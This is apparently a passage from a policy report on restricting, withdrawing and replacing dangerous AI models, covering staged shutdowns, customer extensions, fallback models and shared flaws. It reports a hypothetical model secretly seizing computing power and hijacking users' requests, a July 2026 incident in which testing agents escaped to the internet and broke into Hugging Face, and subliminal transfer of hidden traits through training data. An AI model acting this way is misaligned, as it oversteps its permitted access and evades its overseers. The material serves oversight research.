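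Losing a model can harm research in ways that take years to notice. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) describes how the Commons committee's warning applies to scientists. A laboratory that loses a model for a month can often repeat the work later, so the model would probably count as replaceable under the test. But if the delayed experiment leads to a treatment, patients might receive it a month later without knowing about the delay.

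Calling all of these uses critical would make the label less useful, because it would no longer help an authority decide whether to protect companionship, research or household tasks first. Doing so could also give developers a reason to encourage emotional attachment, since a model with devoted users would be harder to withdraw.

A separate list for people who could suffer serious personal harm would avoid this problem. It would include those who rely on a model because of a disability and those who may be at risk if an AI companion disappears. They would have a claim to warning and help with the change, but not to have a dangerous model kept running. Developers would have to identify these people without collecting more private information than necessary. This is difficult because the conversations that best reveal someone's dependence are often the most personal.

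## Restricting or withdrawing a dangerous model in stages

A developer with a list of critical uses can see whom a withdrawal would hurt most, but still has to decide how much of the model to switch off, for whom and in what order. US law set out no procedure for this in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in one evening. A staged withdrawal can spare users who have no quick alternative, but only if their remaining access is safe, which depends on the kind of danger.

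### The five measures in "Deployment corrections"

The idea of a staged response to a dangerous AI model goes back largely to the 2023 framework by O'Brien and colleagues. They took the procedure from cybersecurity, where teams prepare for attacks, watch for them, respond and then repair the damage. They drew many of the individual measures from earlier research on testing models for extreme risks, and sorted them into five groups:

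- Limits on users: the developer blocks particular people or groups, or cuts off everyone except an approved list.
- Limits on frequency: it caps the number of requests, users or connected applications.
- Limits on features: it filters dangerous answers, shortens the text the model can handle at once, stops customers from retraining the model, or reduces how far the model can act on its own.
- Limits on uses: it bans high-stakes applications, disconnects the model from tools such as a web browser, or offers a version trained for one narrow job.
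- Full shutdown: it takes the model off the market, powers down the computers, destroys the files, or keeps the model offline until an independent review approves its return.

A developer can combine these measures. In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of requests customers can send each hour, which lets them run AI agents without interruption. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. It raises the limit again several months later, after identifying the culprits and improving its monitoring.

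A frequency limit works in this case because the campaign needs many requests. It would be useless against someone who needed only one answer, such as the design of a dangerous virus.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers act on weak evidence when the measure is mild and require stronger evidence for a shutdown. A filter can block a suspicious answer automatically because a false alarm will annoy one customer, whereas shutting down the whole model by mistake could interrupt the work of millions of people.

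The framework covers only models that people reach through the developer or a host the developer controls. It also leaves much of the engineering unfinished. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed deployment corrections among the field's unsolved technical problems.

### What developers now commit to

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, set out a staged withdrawal for a model that turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company could provide immediately. Anthropic would start with interim measures, such as blocking some answers, monitoring use more closely, or sending requests on one subject to a less capable model. If these did not reduce the risk enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less dangerous one until the safeguards were ready. When several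 measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed least for customers.

Anthropic dropped the commitment to withdraw models when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the July version (2026), the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer. It makes firmer commitments to delay only for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and only if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a good case for safety.

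Anthropic (2026) argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is stronger against a long halt in research than against a recall, because a developer that replaces a released model with an older one for three weeks may lose sales but can continue its research. Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This lets it decide quickly, but gives a hospital that relies on the model nothing definite to plan around.

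METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had set conditions for halting deployment. These conditions mainly concern models that become dangerous before suitable safeguards are in place. A developer can hold back a new model more easily than it can withdraw one that customers already use. The count also included Anthropic's 2025 policy, which is no longer in force.

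In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) found that no leading developer's framework provided for halting a model that was already running. Of the forty laws, standards and other AI governance documents Perez also surveyed, only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully set out how to coordinate the stop or when operation could resume.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk. The document Anthropic published under this law also covers how it responds to safety incidents. According to Anthropic, developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. These reports can help officials learn from an incident, but they may arrive long after the developer has had to decide which customers to cut off.

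### Matching the measure to the danger

*Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) distinguishes harm that an AI system causes by itself from harm that some users cause to others through the system. Removing dangerous users can reduce the second kind of harm but does little about the first. The developer also needs to know whether it controls every copy of the model and whether its other models have the same fault.

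| Danger | Measures that may be safe enough | Measures that are likely to fail | Can trusted customers keep the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse the model | Approved users only, with the dangerous features removed | Blocking known attackers while anyone can open a new account | Yes, for limited uses and with secure accounts |
| The model itself acts harmfully | Full shutdown, or removal of a feature if the harm cannot happen without it | Vetting customers or slowing their requests | No, unless the developer can show that removing the feature ends the danger |
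| Someone steals the model files | Finding and shutting down stolen copies, and strengthening the official service | Shutting down only the official service | Usually, unless the thief can use the copy to attack the official service |
| Someone tampers with the files that customers use | Shutting down every affected copy and restoring a verified clean one | Moving trusted customers to another copy of the same files | Only on a copy that the developer has shown to be clean |
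| Related models share a flaw | Testing all of them and moving users to an unaffected model, other software or people | Returning to an older version without testing it | Only if the measures for that type of flaw allow it |

The table gives starting points, and one incident can involve several dangers. Someone might steal a model and then study the copy to find ways around the official version's filters. The developer would then have to deal with both the theft and the misuse of its own service.

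#### Stolen and altered files

If a developer shuts down its service after a model is stolen, customers lose access but the thief can keep using the copy. To shut down the stolen copy, the developer needs help from whoever owns the computers running it. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), running even a freely available model on a large scale requires specialised computers, which are usually in large data centres. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a direct line between law enforcement and cloud companies so the companies can help trace dangerous models and shut them down.

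This would work best against a thief who rents computers from a company that cooperates. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor or control models while they run and found none adequate against a highly capable state operating a model itself. Retraining a model can also remove the safeguards inside it, although controls on the surrounding computer system may survive.

Tampering affects customers more directly. If somebody alters the files behind the official service, every customer receives the altered model. The developer has to restore a clean copy, so it needs to know when the tampering began. If it began a month ago, last week's backup is no safer than the current version.

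#### Flaws shared with other models

The previous version is often the obvious replacement for a faulty model, but it may have the same fault if the two were trained similarly. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, a model secretly takes computing power from other users. Its developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has tested that model for the same behaviour. The developer also asks other companies not to give internet access to any model trained with more than 70% as much computing power as the faulty one. The rule is crude, because a smaller model could have the fault and a larger one might not, but companies could apply it before anyone had developed a proper test.

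Developers also need to find out whether a flaw is in the model or in the safeguards around it. For example, a flaw in Fable 5's filters would not necessarily have made Mythos 5 more dangerous, since Mythos 5 already had fewer filters. But a flaw in the underlying model they shared could have affected both.

### Why vetting customers does not make a model safe

If the danger comes from misuse, it makes sense to restore access for vetted customers first, as the US government did with Mythos 5 in June 2026. Vetting reduces the number of people who might ask for something harmful. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed fewer safeguards for trusted users only if equivalent protection came from other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring, records of use and a plan for incidents.

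Suppose a model has a million public users, and one in 10,000 wants to use it for an attack. That makes 100 potential attackers. If the developer restricts access to 10,000 employees of approved organisations, the same proportion would mean about one potential attacker. Proper vetting might reduce the number further.

Now suppose the users are all honest, but the model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks. If the 10,000 approved employees each give it 100 tasks a day, it will still cause harm about 100 times a day. The harm may be worse than before, because approved organisations are more likely to use the model on hospital records or payment systems.

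O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that takes computing power. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of the model's answers are irrelevant to the questions. The share rises to 30% over the next hour. A safety system then cuts off everyone except a small group of essential customers, but those customers still get irrelevant answers. The security team eventually notices that the strange answers all concern biology. One copy of the model has been trying to develop an antiviral drug and has replaced other users' requests with its own.

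The chief executive and the head of security were asleep, so the team leader followed a written plan and shut down the model without waiting for them. The approved list had kept the service running for essential customers, but it had also left them exposed to the fault. The team took until about five in the morning to analyse the problem.

The automatic alarm could also miss a widespread fault. It was set to go off when users marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, but people saw only about a tenth of the faulty answers, while other software received the rest. If users marked every faulty answer they saw, and the alarm measured these as a share of all answers, a 15% fault rate would produce only 1.5% complaints, and the alarm would not go off until the fault rate reached 30%. A developer whose model works mostly through agents therefore needs checks that do not rely on people to notice bad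 answers.

Vetting customers could not have prevented an incident in July 2026, because the developer, OpenAI, was running the agents itself. It was testing how well about 1,200 agents could carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards, when the agents found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet. According to Perez, some 700 of them broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

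### A dangerous model hour by hour

In this invented example, the public, a hospital and a bank all use the same model. The hospital uses it to draft doctors' notes and to check new prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The bank, from the earlier examples, uses it to sort newly reported software flaws, now 400 a day, and to write repairs.

At 2 p.m. on Wednesday, a researcher tells the developer about a form of words that makes the model write working attacks on common business software. The developer then withdraws access in this order:

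| Time | Public and most businesses | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | Normal access while the developer checks the report | Normal access | Normal access |
| 3 p.m. | No new accounts, web browsing or running of code | Warning to prepare its fallbacks | Warning to prepare its fallbacks |
| 4 p.m. | Access ends and the developer offers an older model | Note-taking ends and only prescription checks continue | Repairs end and only the sorting of flaws continues |
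| 10 p.m. | No access | All access ends | Sorting continues |
| Thursday, 4 p.m. | No access | No access | All access ends |

By 3 p.m. the developer has reproduced the attack in nine out of ten attempts and suspended 30 accounts that used similar wording. Switching off the model's browsing and its ability to run code makes attacks harder, but an attacker can still copy the code it writes and run it elsewhere. The developer therefore decides to end general access at 4 p.m.

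The public and most businesses lose access first because there are millions of them and the developer cannot check who they all are. Most can also switch that afternoon to an older model, which the developer has tested against the new method. Automated agents stop with a clear error message instead of switching to the older model automatically, so that a weaker model doesn't finish the job without anyone knowing.

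The hospital does not need an extension for its notes, because doctors can type them, and the warning at 3 p.m. gives them time to start recording details themselves. Pharmacists can check prescriptions by hand, but a drill last month showed that the hospital needs six hours to bring in enough staff. It therefore keeps using the model until 10 p.m., but only for prescription checks.

The bank has arranged for a security company to send eight specialists within 24 hours. Until they arrive, the model may sort flaws by urgency but may not write or repair code. The bank gets the longer extension because its specialists take longer to arrive and a sudden stop could leave serious flaws hidden among hundreds of minor ones.

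During the extension, both organisations use a restricted service. It can give the hospital only the answers "no problem found" or "ask a pharmacist", and the bank only one of four urgency ratings, so attackers who broke into the bank's account could not obtain attack code. They might still manipulate the service into giving a serious flaw a low rating, so bank staff check a sample of the ratings by hand. The developer can offer this service at short notice only because it built and tested it beforehand.

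By Thursday afternoon, only five of the eight specialists have arrived, and the bank asks for another day. The developer refuses. At ten minutes per flaw, five people working eight hours can sort 240 of the day's 400 flaws. They start with systems connected to the internet and leave the other 160 flaws until more help arrives. Leaving those flaws unsorted increases the bank's risk, but keeping the model on would have prolonged the risk to everyone else.

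Suppose instead that at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, the developer finds that the model has been marking certain serious flaws as minor even though nobody has attacked it. The danger now comes from the model itself, so the developer ends both extensions immediately. The hospital's on-call pharmacists check the most dangerous drugs first, and the bank's own staff sort what they can. The times in the table are upper limits, so neither customer can insist on the full period.

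### What evidence an extension should require

Before granting an extension, the developer should have five pieces of evidence:

- an explanation of who outside the organisation would suffer serious harm if access ended immediately, and how soon
- a recent test showing how long the fallback takes to start
- tests showing that the dangerous method does not work through the restricted service
- records showing no sign that anyone has broken into the customer's account
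- the name of the person responsible for switching to the fallback and the time at which it will happen

Without the fallback test, an extension could reward customers for being unprepared. If a bank could keep the model by showing that it had no alternative, it would save money by never arranging one. An extension should give a prepared customer time to start its fallback, and the test result should determine how much time it gets.

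A hospital that has neglected to prepare is a harder case, because its patients had no say in whether it prepared. A regulator might give it the same six hours as a prepared hospital and then require it to write a plan. Allowing more time would reward the neglect and keep the dangerous model in use because one customer failed to prepare.

The customer has a reason to exaggerate its needs, and the developer's sales staff have a reason to agree. The developer's safety team should therefore decide whether to grant an extension, using criteria it set before the incident. Where a regulator oversees the service, the developer could send the regulator the evidence immediately and let it shorten the extension. Neither the developer nor the regulator could grant an extension that a government order forbids.

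The extension should also end automatically. The developer can give the bank an access key that expires at 4 p.m. on Thursday, so that no employee has to remember to revoke it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that a powerful model that misses a required check-in should lose some capabilities but not shut down immediately. That is a sensible way to keep services running when the model is probably safe and the operator is merely late. But during a dangerous model's extension, the customer is already using a restricted version, so the next step should be to switch it off.

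*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on replacing parts of AI systems safely, similarly recommends that when there is serious uncertainty, a system should restrict itself or wait for a review instead of carrying on silently. By this principle, access should end when the extension runs out, even if the developer's safety team is still arguing.

Restoring the model requires more evidence than a short extension does, because everyone would regain access. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved. If no reliable fix exists, the developer may have to retire the model permanently. O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to write exceptions into contracts that promise a certain level of availability, because a company might otherwise bring back an unsafe model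 to avoid paying its customers for the interruption.

### Whether continuity planning delays a shutdown

A developer that promises to protect hospitals and banks may use them as an excuse to delay withdrawing a dangerous model. If one hospital says its fallback is not ready, the developer could keep the model running for everyone and call the delay responsible. Each customer added to a protected list would give the developer another reason to wait. Customers might also use the model for more important work because they believe its withdrawal would be safe.

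This objection builds on O'Brien and colleagues' own concern that dependence makes developers less willing to withdraw models. Customers may move to a competitor during a long shutdown and never return, so a careful company could lose business to a careless one. A developer that expects these losses may demand too much evidence before acting, or put too little effort into building the means to shut a model down. Users can also pressure a developer into reversing a withdrawal, as they did with GPT-4o in August 2025.

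Users can become dependent on a model whether or not anyone plans for its loss. Without a plan, the developer has to choose between keeping a dangerous model running and causing the full disruption of withdrawing it. A prepared substitute reduces the disruption, so the developer can justify a shutdown with less evidence of danger.

Suppose a researcher reports a danger that, if real, would cause £50 million of harm for each day the model stays on. Shutting the model down would cost users £8 million a day if they have no substitutes and £1 million if they do. If these are the only costs, a shutdown is worthwhile when the chance that the report is right, multiplied by £50 million, exceeds the cost to users. That chance has to be above 16% without substitutes, but only above 2% with them.

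The developer may make a different calculation, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose it expects to pay only a tenth of the £50 million in harm, but would lose as much in business from a shutdown as the shutdown costs users. Without substitutes, it would lose £8 million by shutting down and at most £5 million by carrying on, so it would have no financial reason to shut down even if it were certain of the danger. With substitutes, it would have a financial reason to shut down if the chance of harm exceeded 20%. Having substitutes ready helps, but the developer would still wait until the chance of harm was ten times the level at which it should act.

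Regulators could reduce this gap by making developers pay for more of the harm when they fail to act. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies insure one another, as shipowners do, through a shared fund that covers some of the losses when one of them has to withdraw a model. The fund would need strict rules, or a company might take more risks with a release because its competitors would help pay for the withdrawal.

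There is little direct evidence on whether planning speeds up or slows down shutdowns. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in under five hours while an older model remained available, but it was obeying a government order, so the case does not show what a developer would choose to do. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80% of them, nobody had stopped the system. Problems stopped early may never enter the records, so this figure is not the failure rate for all dangerous systems. Two language models classified the incidents, and they may have made some of the same mistakes.

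According to Perez, when AI systems caused economic, social or information-related harm and someone could have stopped them, the main thing missing was usually clear authority to stop them. For physical harm and for agents, it was mostly the technical means to do so. A bank's fallback would not solve either problem, so the developer also has to decide in advance who can order a shutdown and test that the order works.

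In some industries, an immediate stop is itself dangerous. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where a sudden shutdown can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent. Switching off an AI model does not normally make the model more dangerous, although it may leave an agent's work half finished or a patient waiting. The stages exist to protect users, so the developer should be free to skip them when the danger is too great.

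A continuity plan can state that an unfinished fallback is never a reason to keep the model available to everyone. Cases are harder when a substitute could not start quickly enough and even a short extension of access would be too dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues mention that for decisions about launching nuclear weapons, it may be better to limit the use of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback.

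## Preparing substitutes for a withdrawn model

An organisation that loses a model can turn to an older model from the same developer, a rival's model, an open-weight model run on its own computers, or people and ordinary software. These fallbacks differ mainly in which withdrawals they would survive, and those that would survive the widest range are generally the hardest to keep ready.

### Four fallbacks compared

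The switching times in this table are rough estimates. The shorter ones assume that the organisation has already tested and approved the fallback.

| Fallback | Time to switch | Loss of quality | Security and data | What it would survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, same developer | Minutes to hours | Mainly on the hardest tasks | Same contract, but possibly the same flaw | Loss of one model |
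| Rival's model | Hours to days, or months without approval | Often small on average, but uneven | A second company sees the data | Loss of one developer |
| Open-weight model run locally | Hours, or months if the organisation must buy computers | Larger on the hardest tasks | Data stays in-house, but so does responsibility for safeguards | Loss of every outside developer and cloud, unless the law forbids its use |
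| Work without AI | Minutes to days | Slower, and sometimes less accurate | More staff may see the data | Any withdrawal, if enough people can do the work |

Switching to an older model from the same developer keeps the account, contract and data rules the same, but the older model may not be good enough. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software project that stopped in June 2026 because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it than Fable 5. This option also lasts only as long as the developer keeps older models online. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Kim, although it has promised to preserve the files of retired models. It could in principle bring one back in an emergency, but would need to find computers to run it and test it again.

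A substitute from a rival developer also protects an organisation if all of the original developer's models become unavailable, but the organisation has to let another company see its data. Joanna Chen, head of security at the software company Dashlane, is quoted in IT Brew advising companies to isolate data in advance and know what goes where. An organisation that has done this can decide much faster what a new supplier may see.

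An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has to provide its own safeguards and security fixes. Renting such a model from a cloud company is cheaper to set up, but the organisation would lose access if that company failed. Open-weight models lag behind the best proprietary ones, which matters more for finding software flaws than for summarising letters. The consultancy Control Risks argues that smaller, open or local models could serve a significant share of business uses well.

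An organisation can also use several fallbacks in turn. A bank might use an older model for the first afternoon while it moves its work to a rival developer's model, and keep enough trained staff to do the most urgent work by hand if both models become unavailable.

### What makes switching hard

Changing a model's name in a program takes seconds, but programmers first have to find every place it appears. In Kim's study of public software projects, 94% of migrations away from a retired model involved editing the code, because programmers had written the model's name there instead of in a settings file. The median migration came 39 days after the model shut down. Migrating typically added 63 lines of code to applications that use agents and 155 to those that search stored documents.

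*Total Recall*, advice on the June suspension from the research firm Forrester, recommends software that can send requests to any of several providers. This should make switching easier, but somebody still has to notice that the model is being withdrawn and choose another. Few of the projects Kim studied had such software, and 70% of those that did still switched late, compared with 72% of those that did not.

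#### Prompts

A prompt is the text, including instructions, that an application sends to a model. Programmers adjust the instructions until they work with one model, and the same instructions may work less well with another.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a product from the company Tursio that turns questions into database searches. Its prompts passed all the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, the model they were written for, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. In one failure, the newer models treated a column called TIMES_LATE as date-related. The rewritten prompts passed every test on GPT-4.1.

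Each search in Tursio's product calls a model 33 times on average. If every call had an independent 2% chance of going wrong, about 49% of searches would contain at least one error. The company's tests do not measure this directly, but because errors can accumulate across calls, a substitute needs to be more reliable for a long chain of steps than for a single question.

Other experiments found that prompts written for one model can work well on another. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They tried three ways of adapting the old prompt to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and none was clearly better than the unchanged prompt.

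How well a prompt tuned for one model works on another depends on the prompt and the pair of models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that prompts tuned for one of eleven models lowered the others' accuracy by an average of 1.4%. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), one prompt tuned on chess puzzles improved all seven other models. Another, which had helped its own model the most, made five of the other seven worse. An organisation therefore has to test its own prompts on its fallback model rather than rely on the average.

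#### Tool connections

Agents work through software that lets a model open files, run commands and decide when it has finished. This software can contain assumptions about one model's habits. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a program that asked the model to confirm it had finished by using a "task complete" tool a second time. A GPT model sometimes wrote that it was done instead of using the tool. When the program warned the model that it had not used a tool, the model ran a command that did nothing, and the cycle began again. Such runs usually lasted hundreds of rounds.

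How well a model performs depends partly on the agent software it runs in. In *OS-Bench* (2026), agents moved software from one operating system to another. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 24 tasks with an agent program called OpenHands and 18 with Claude Code, its lowest score. GPT-5.6 Luna did best with Claude Code. *SkVM* (2026) found that the choice of agent software changed results about as much as the choice of model. A substitute that performs well in its developer's tests may therefore do much worse in a customer's system.

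#### Stored data

An agent that works on a task for weeks keeps a record of what it has done, and a replacement has to continue from that record. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that the replacement also picks up its predecessor's way of working. They switched models partway through shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks, using a stronger and a weaker version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5.

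When the weaker model took over from the stronger one, it completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the full record and 14.7% with only a summary. The stronger model did better with a summary when it took over from the weaker one, completing 29.9%, compared with 23.7% with the full record.

A fallback is often weaker than the model it replaces, so these results suggest giving the fallback the full record, then summarising its work when the better model returns. Sharing the full record would be unwise if the developer withdrew the first model for harmful behaviour, since the fallback might copy that behaviour. The experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may be less easily influenced.

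#### Safety tests and approval

A substitute can be better on average and still fail at something the old model did reliably. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 test questions 50 times. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

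| Change of model | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | -4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | -3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

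Small departures from the required format caused almost all of the last decline. When the scoring ignored them, the decline was only 0.04 points. A program expecting an exact format could reject an answer over a misplaced heading that a person might not notice. Casey and colleagues ruled out two open-weight OpenAI models for this reason. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until they added examples of correct answers to the prompt.

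Safety results do not carry over either. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), an agent followed its rules 97.1% of the time on the open-weight model Gemma and 93.8% of the time on GLM, another open-weight model. An agent moved from Gemma to GLM would therefore break its rules about twice as often, 6.2% of the time instead of 2.9%. An organisation that had tested the agent on Gemma for leaks of patient data would have to repeat the tests on GLM.

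Getting a substitute model approved can take longer than the engineering. Before Casey and colleagues compared any models' answers, their company had rejected many models over bias, privacy, licensing, cost or where the data would be stored. Of the five finalists, only Qwen3-32B was available in all four non-US regions they list. They chose it for most of the work, and it gave more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku. A regulated organisation may also need an outside authority's permission, so it should get its fallback approved while the original model is still running. The approval should cover the model together with its prompts and tools.

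### How much work the other providers could take

A customer with a tested and approved substitute still needs the substitute's provider to have enough spare computing capacity for the customer's work. In a hypothetical example, three developers together serve 100 units of demand, and each normally uses 80% of its computing capacity.

| Developer | Demand it serves | Full capacity | Spare capacity |
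|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 35 | 43.75 | 8.75 |
| C | 25 | 31.25 | 6.25 |

If A disappears along with its computers, B and C can absorb 15 of its 40 units of work, or 37.5%, which leaves 25 units unserved. If C disappears instead, A and B can absorb 18.75 of its 25 units, or 75%. Losing a larger provider means that customers have more work to move and fewer computers are left to take it.

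The same calculation works for other figures. If the lost developer serves a share *s* of all demand and every developer uses a fraction *u* of its capacity, the others can absorb this fraction of the lost work, up to a maximum of 1:

(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) ÷ (*s* × *u*)

This equals 1 only when *u* equals 1 − *s*. B and C could therefore take all of A's work only if they normally used no more than 60% of their capacity. They would need a third more computers, and they have little commercial reason to pay for machines that mostly sit idle.

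#### When only the model is withdrawn

If A withdraws its newest model but keeps its computers, it can run an older model on them. If that model needs the same computing for each unit of work, A can still serve all 40 units. Even if it needed twice as much, A could serve 25 units and its rivals could take the other 15.

Losing one model mainly reduces the quality of service, while losing a large developer also reduces the computing capacity available. A regulator that wanted to make withdrawals easier could ask developers to keep an older, tested model ready to load. This would cost much less than asking every rival to keep enough spare computers, but it would not help if the older model had the same dangerous flaw.

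#### Why there must be an order of priority

Suppose 5 of A's 40 units are critical uses, such as sorting serious security flaws at banks. B and C together have 15 units of spare capacity, three times what the critical uses need. But if they offer every former customer of A the same share of its usual work, each gets 37.5%. The critical uses then receive less than 2 of the 5 units they need, while B and C use most of their spare capacity for less urgent work.

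Serving customers in the order they arrive would favour those whose software retries fastest. Selling the capacity to the highest bidder could let an advertising company outbid a hospital. To protect critical uses, somebody has to decide beforehand which customers get served first.

A public authority would probably need to set or approve the order in which customers are served, because competition law may prevent rivals from dividing up customers among themselves. The authority could put critical uses and people at risk of serious personal harm first, then rank other work by how long it can wait. B and C could also free another 6 units by delaying a tenth of their existing customers' work, if their contracts allow it.

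### Why alternatives can fail together

The calculation assumes that B and C keep working when A fails, but all three may run in the same data centre. Users displaced from A may also overload B and C, which is one possible explanation for the overlapping outages of September 2026. A customer can reduce the risk of a shared data centre by asking each supplier where its model runs and choosing a fallback on a different cloud. Many will have to ask their software vendors too, since Forrester warns that a vendor without a tested fallback passes the risk on to its customers.

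#### Shared legal exposure

A European or Chinese backup would protect foreign customers from a US order that covered several American developers. Forrester argues that replacing an American supplier with a foreign one only moves the risk, because the new supplier is also subject to a government. That is a good argument against replacing American models entirely, but a much weaker one against keeping a foreign backup, which Forrester suggests exploring, because the customer would lose both models only if both governments acted.

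The backup also has to be legal to use. Control Risks notes that European and Chinese models have their own data-handling rules, which may conflict with a global company's existing obligations. For example, the only model still available to a hospital could be in a country where the hospital is not allowed to send patients' records.

#### Shared training

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

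*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Shared training data is one likely cause. The models may also have seen some of the answers during training, which would distort the figures.

Errors shared by a model and its substitute matter most when a developer withdraws the model because of its mistakes. If a model misses a certain kind of fraud, the rival model a bank switches to may miss it too. Shared errors matter less after a contract dispute or a bankruptcy, because the first model's answers were not the reason it was withdrawn.

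Developers also train models on text written by other models, and this may pass on traits that the text does not appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard anything that is not a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then sometimes says cats when asked for its favourite animal. If a harmful trait spread this way, a developer could not catch it by reading the training data.

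Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that had started from different random settings. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports a much weaker effect between different models. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of training runs produced a clear effect, and the chance of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When they came from two different model families, 14% of runs produced a clear effect, and the typical rise was 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise concludes that the signal depends partly on features specific to each model.

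Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile too. It usually weakened or vanished when they changed the student's standing instructions. They also reported that it disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of a small added part, but Tang and colleagues produced it with full retraining.

These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal, and do not show that a dangerous flaw has spread between rival companies' models. They give more reason to worry about products that share a base model. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, was built on Kimi K2.5. A customer who uses one such product as a backup for another should assume that they may share flaws until tests show otherwise.

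### Whether people can still do the work

Work without AI avoids all these shared causes, but it depends on skills that people may lose. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study.

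In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. After that, the examination date determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

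Before they began using the AI tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. At those rates, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI.

The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without experience of AI, so something other than that experience may explain the result. The two groups of patients differed in sex and sedation. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but did not report how long doctors spent looking. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the tool arrived. Doctors may have found less because they were tired. Osmani also doubts that people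 with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. By contrast, a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), found no significant loss of skill in either experienced or inexperienced doctors after adjusting for differences between patients. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after.

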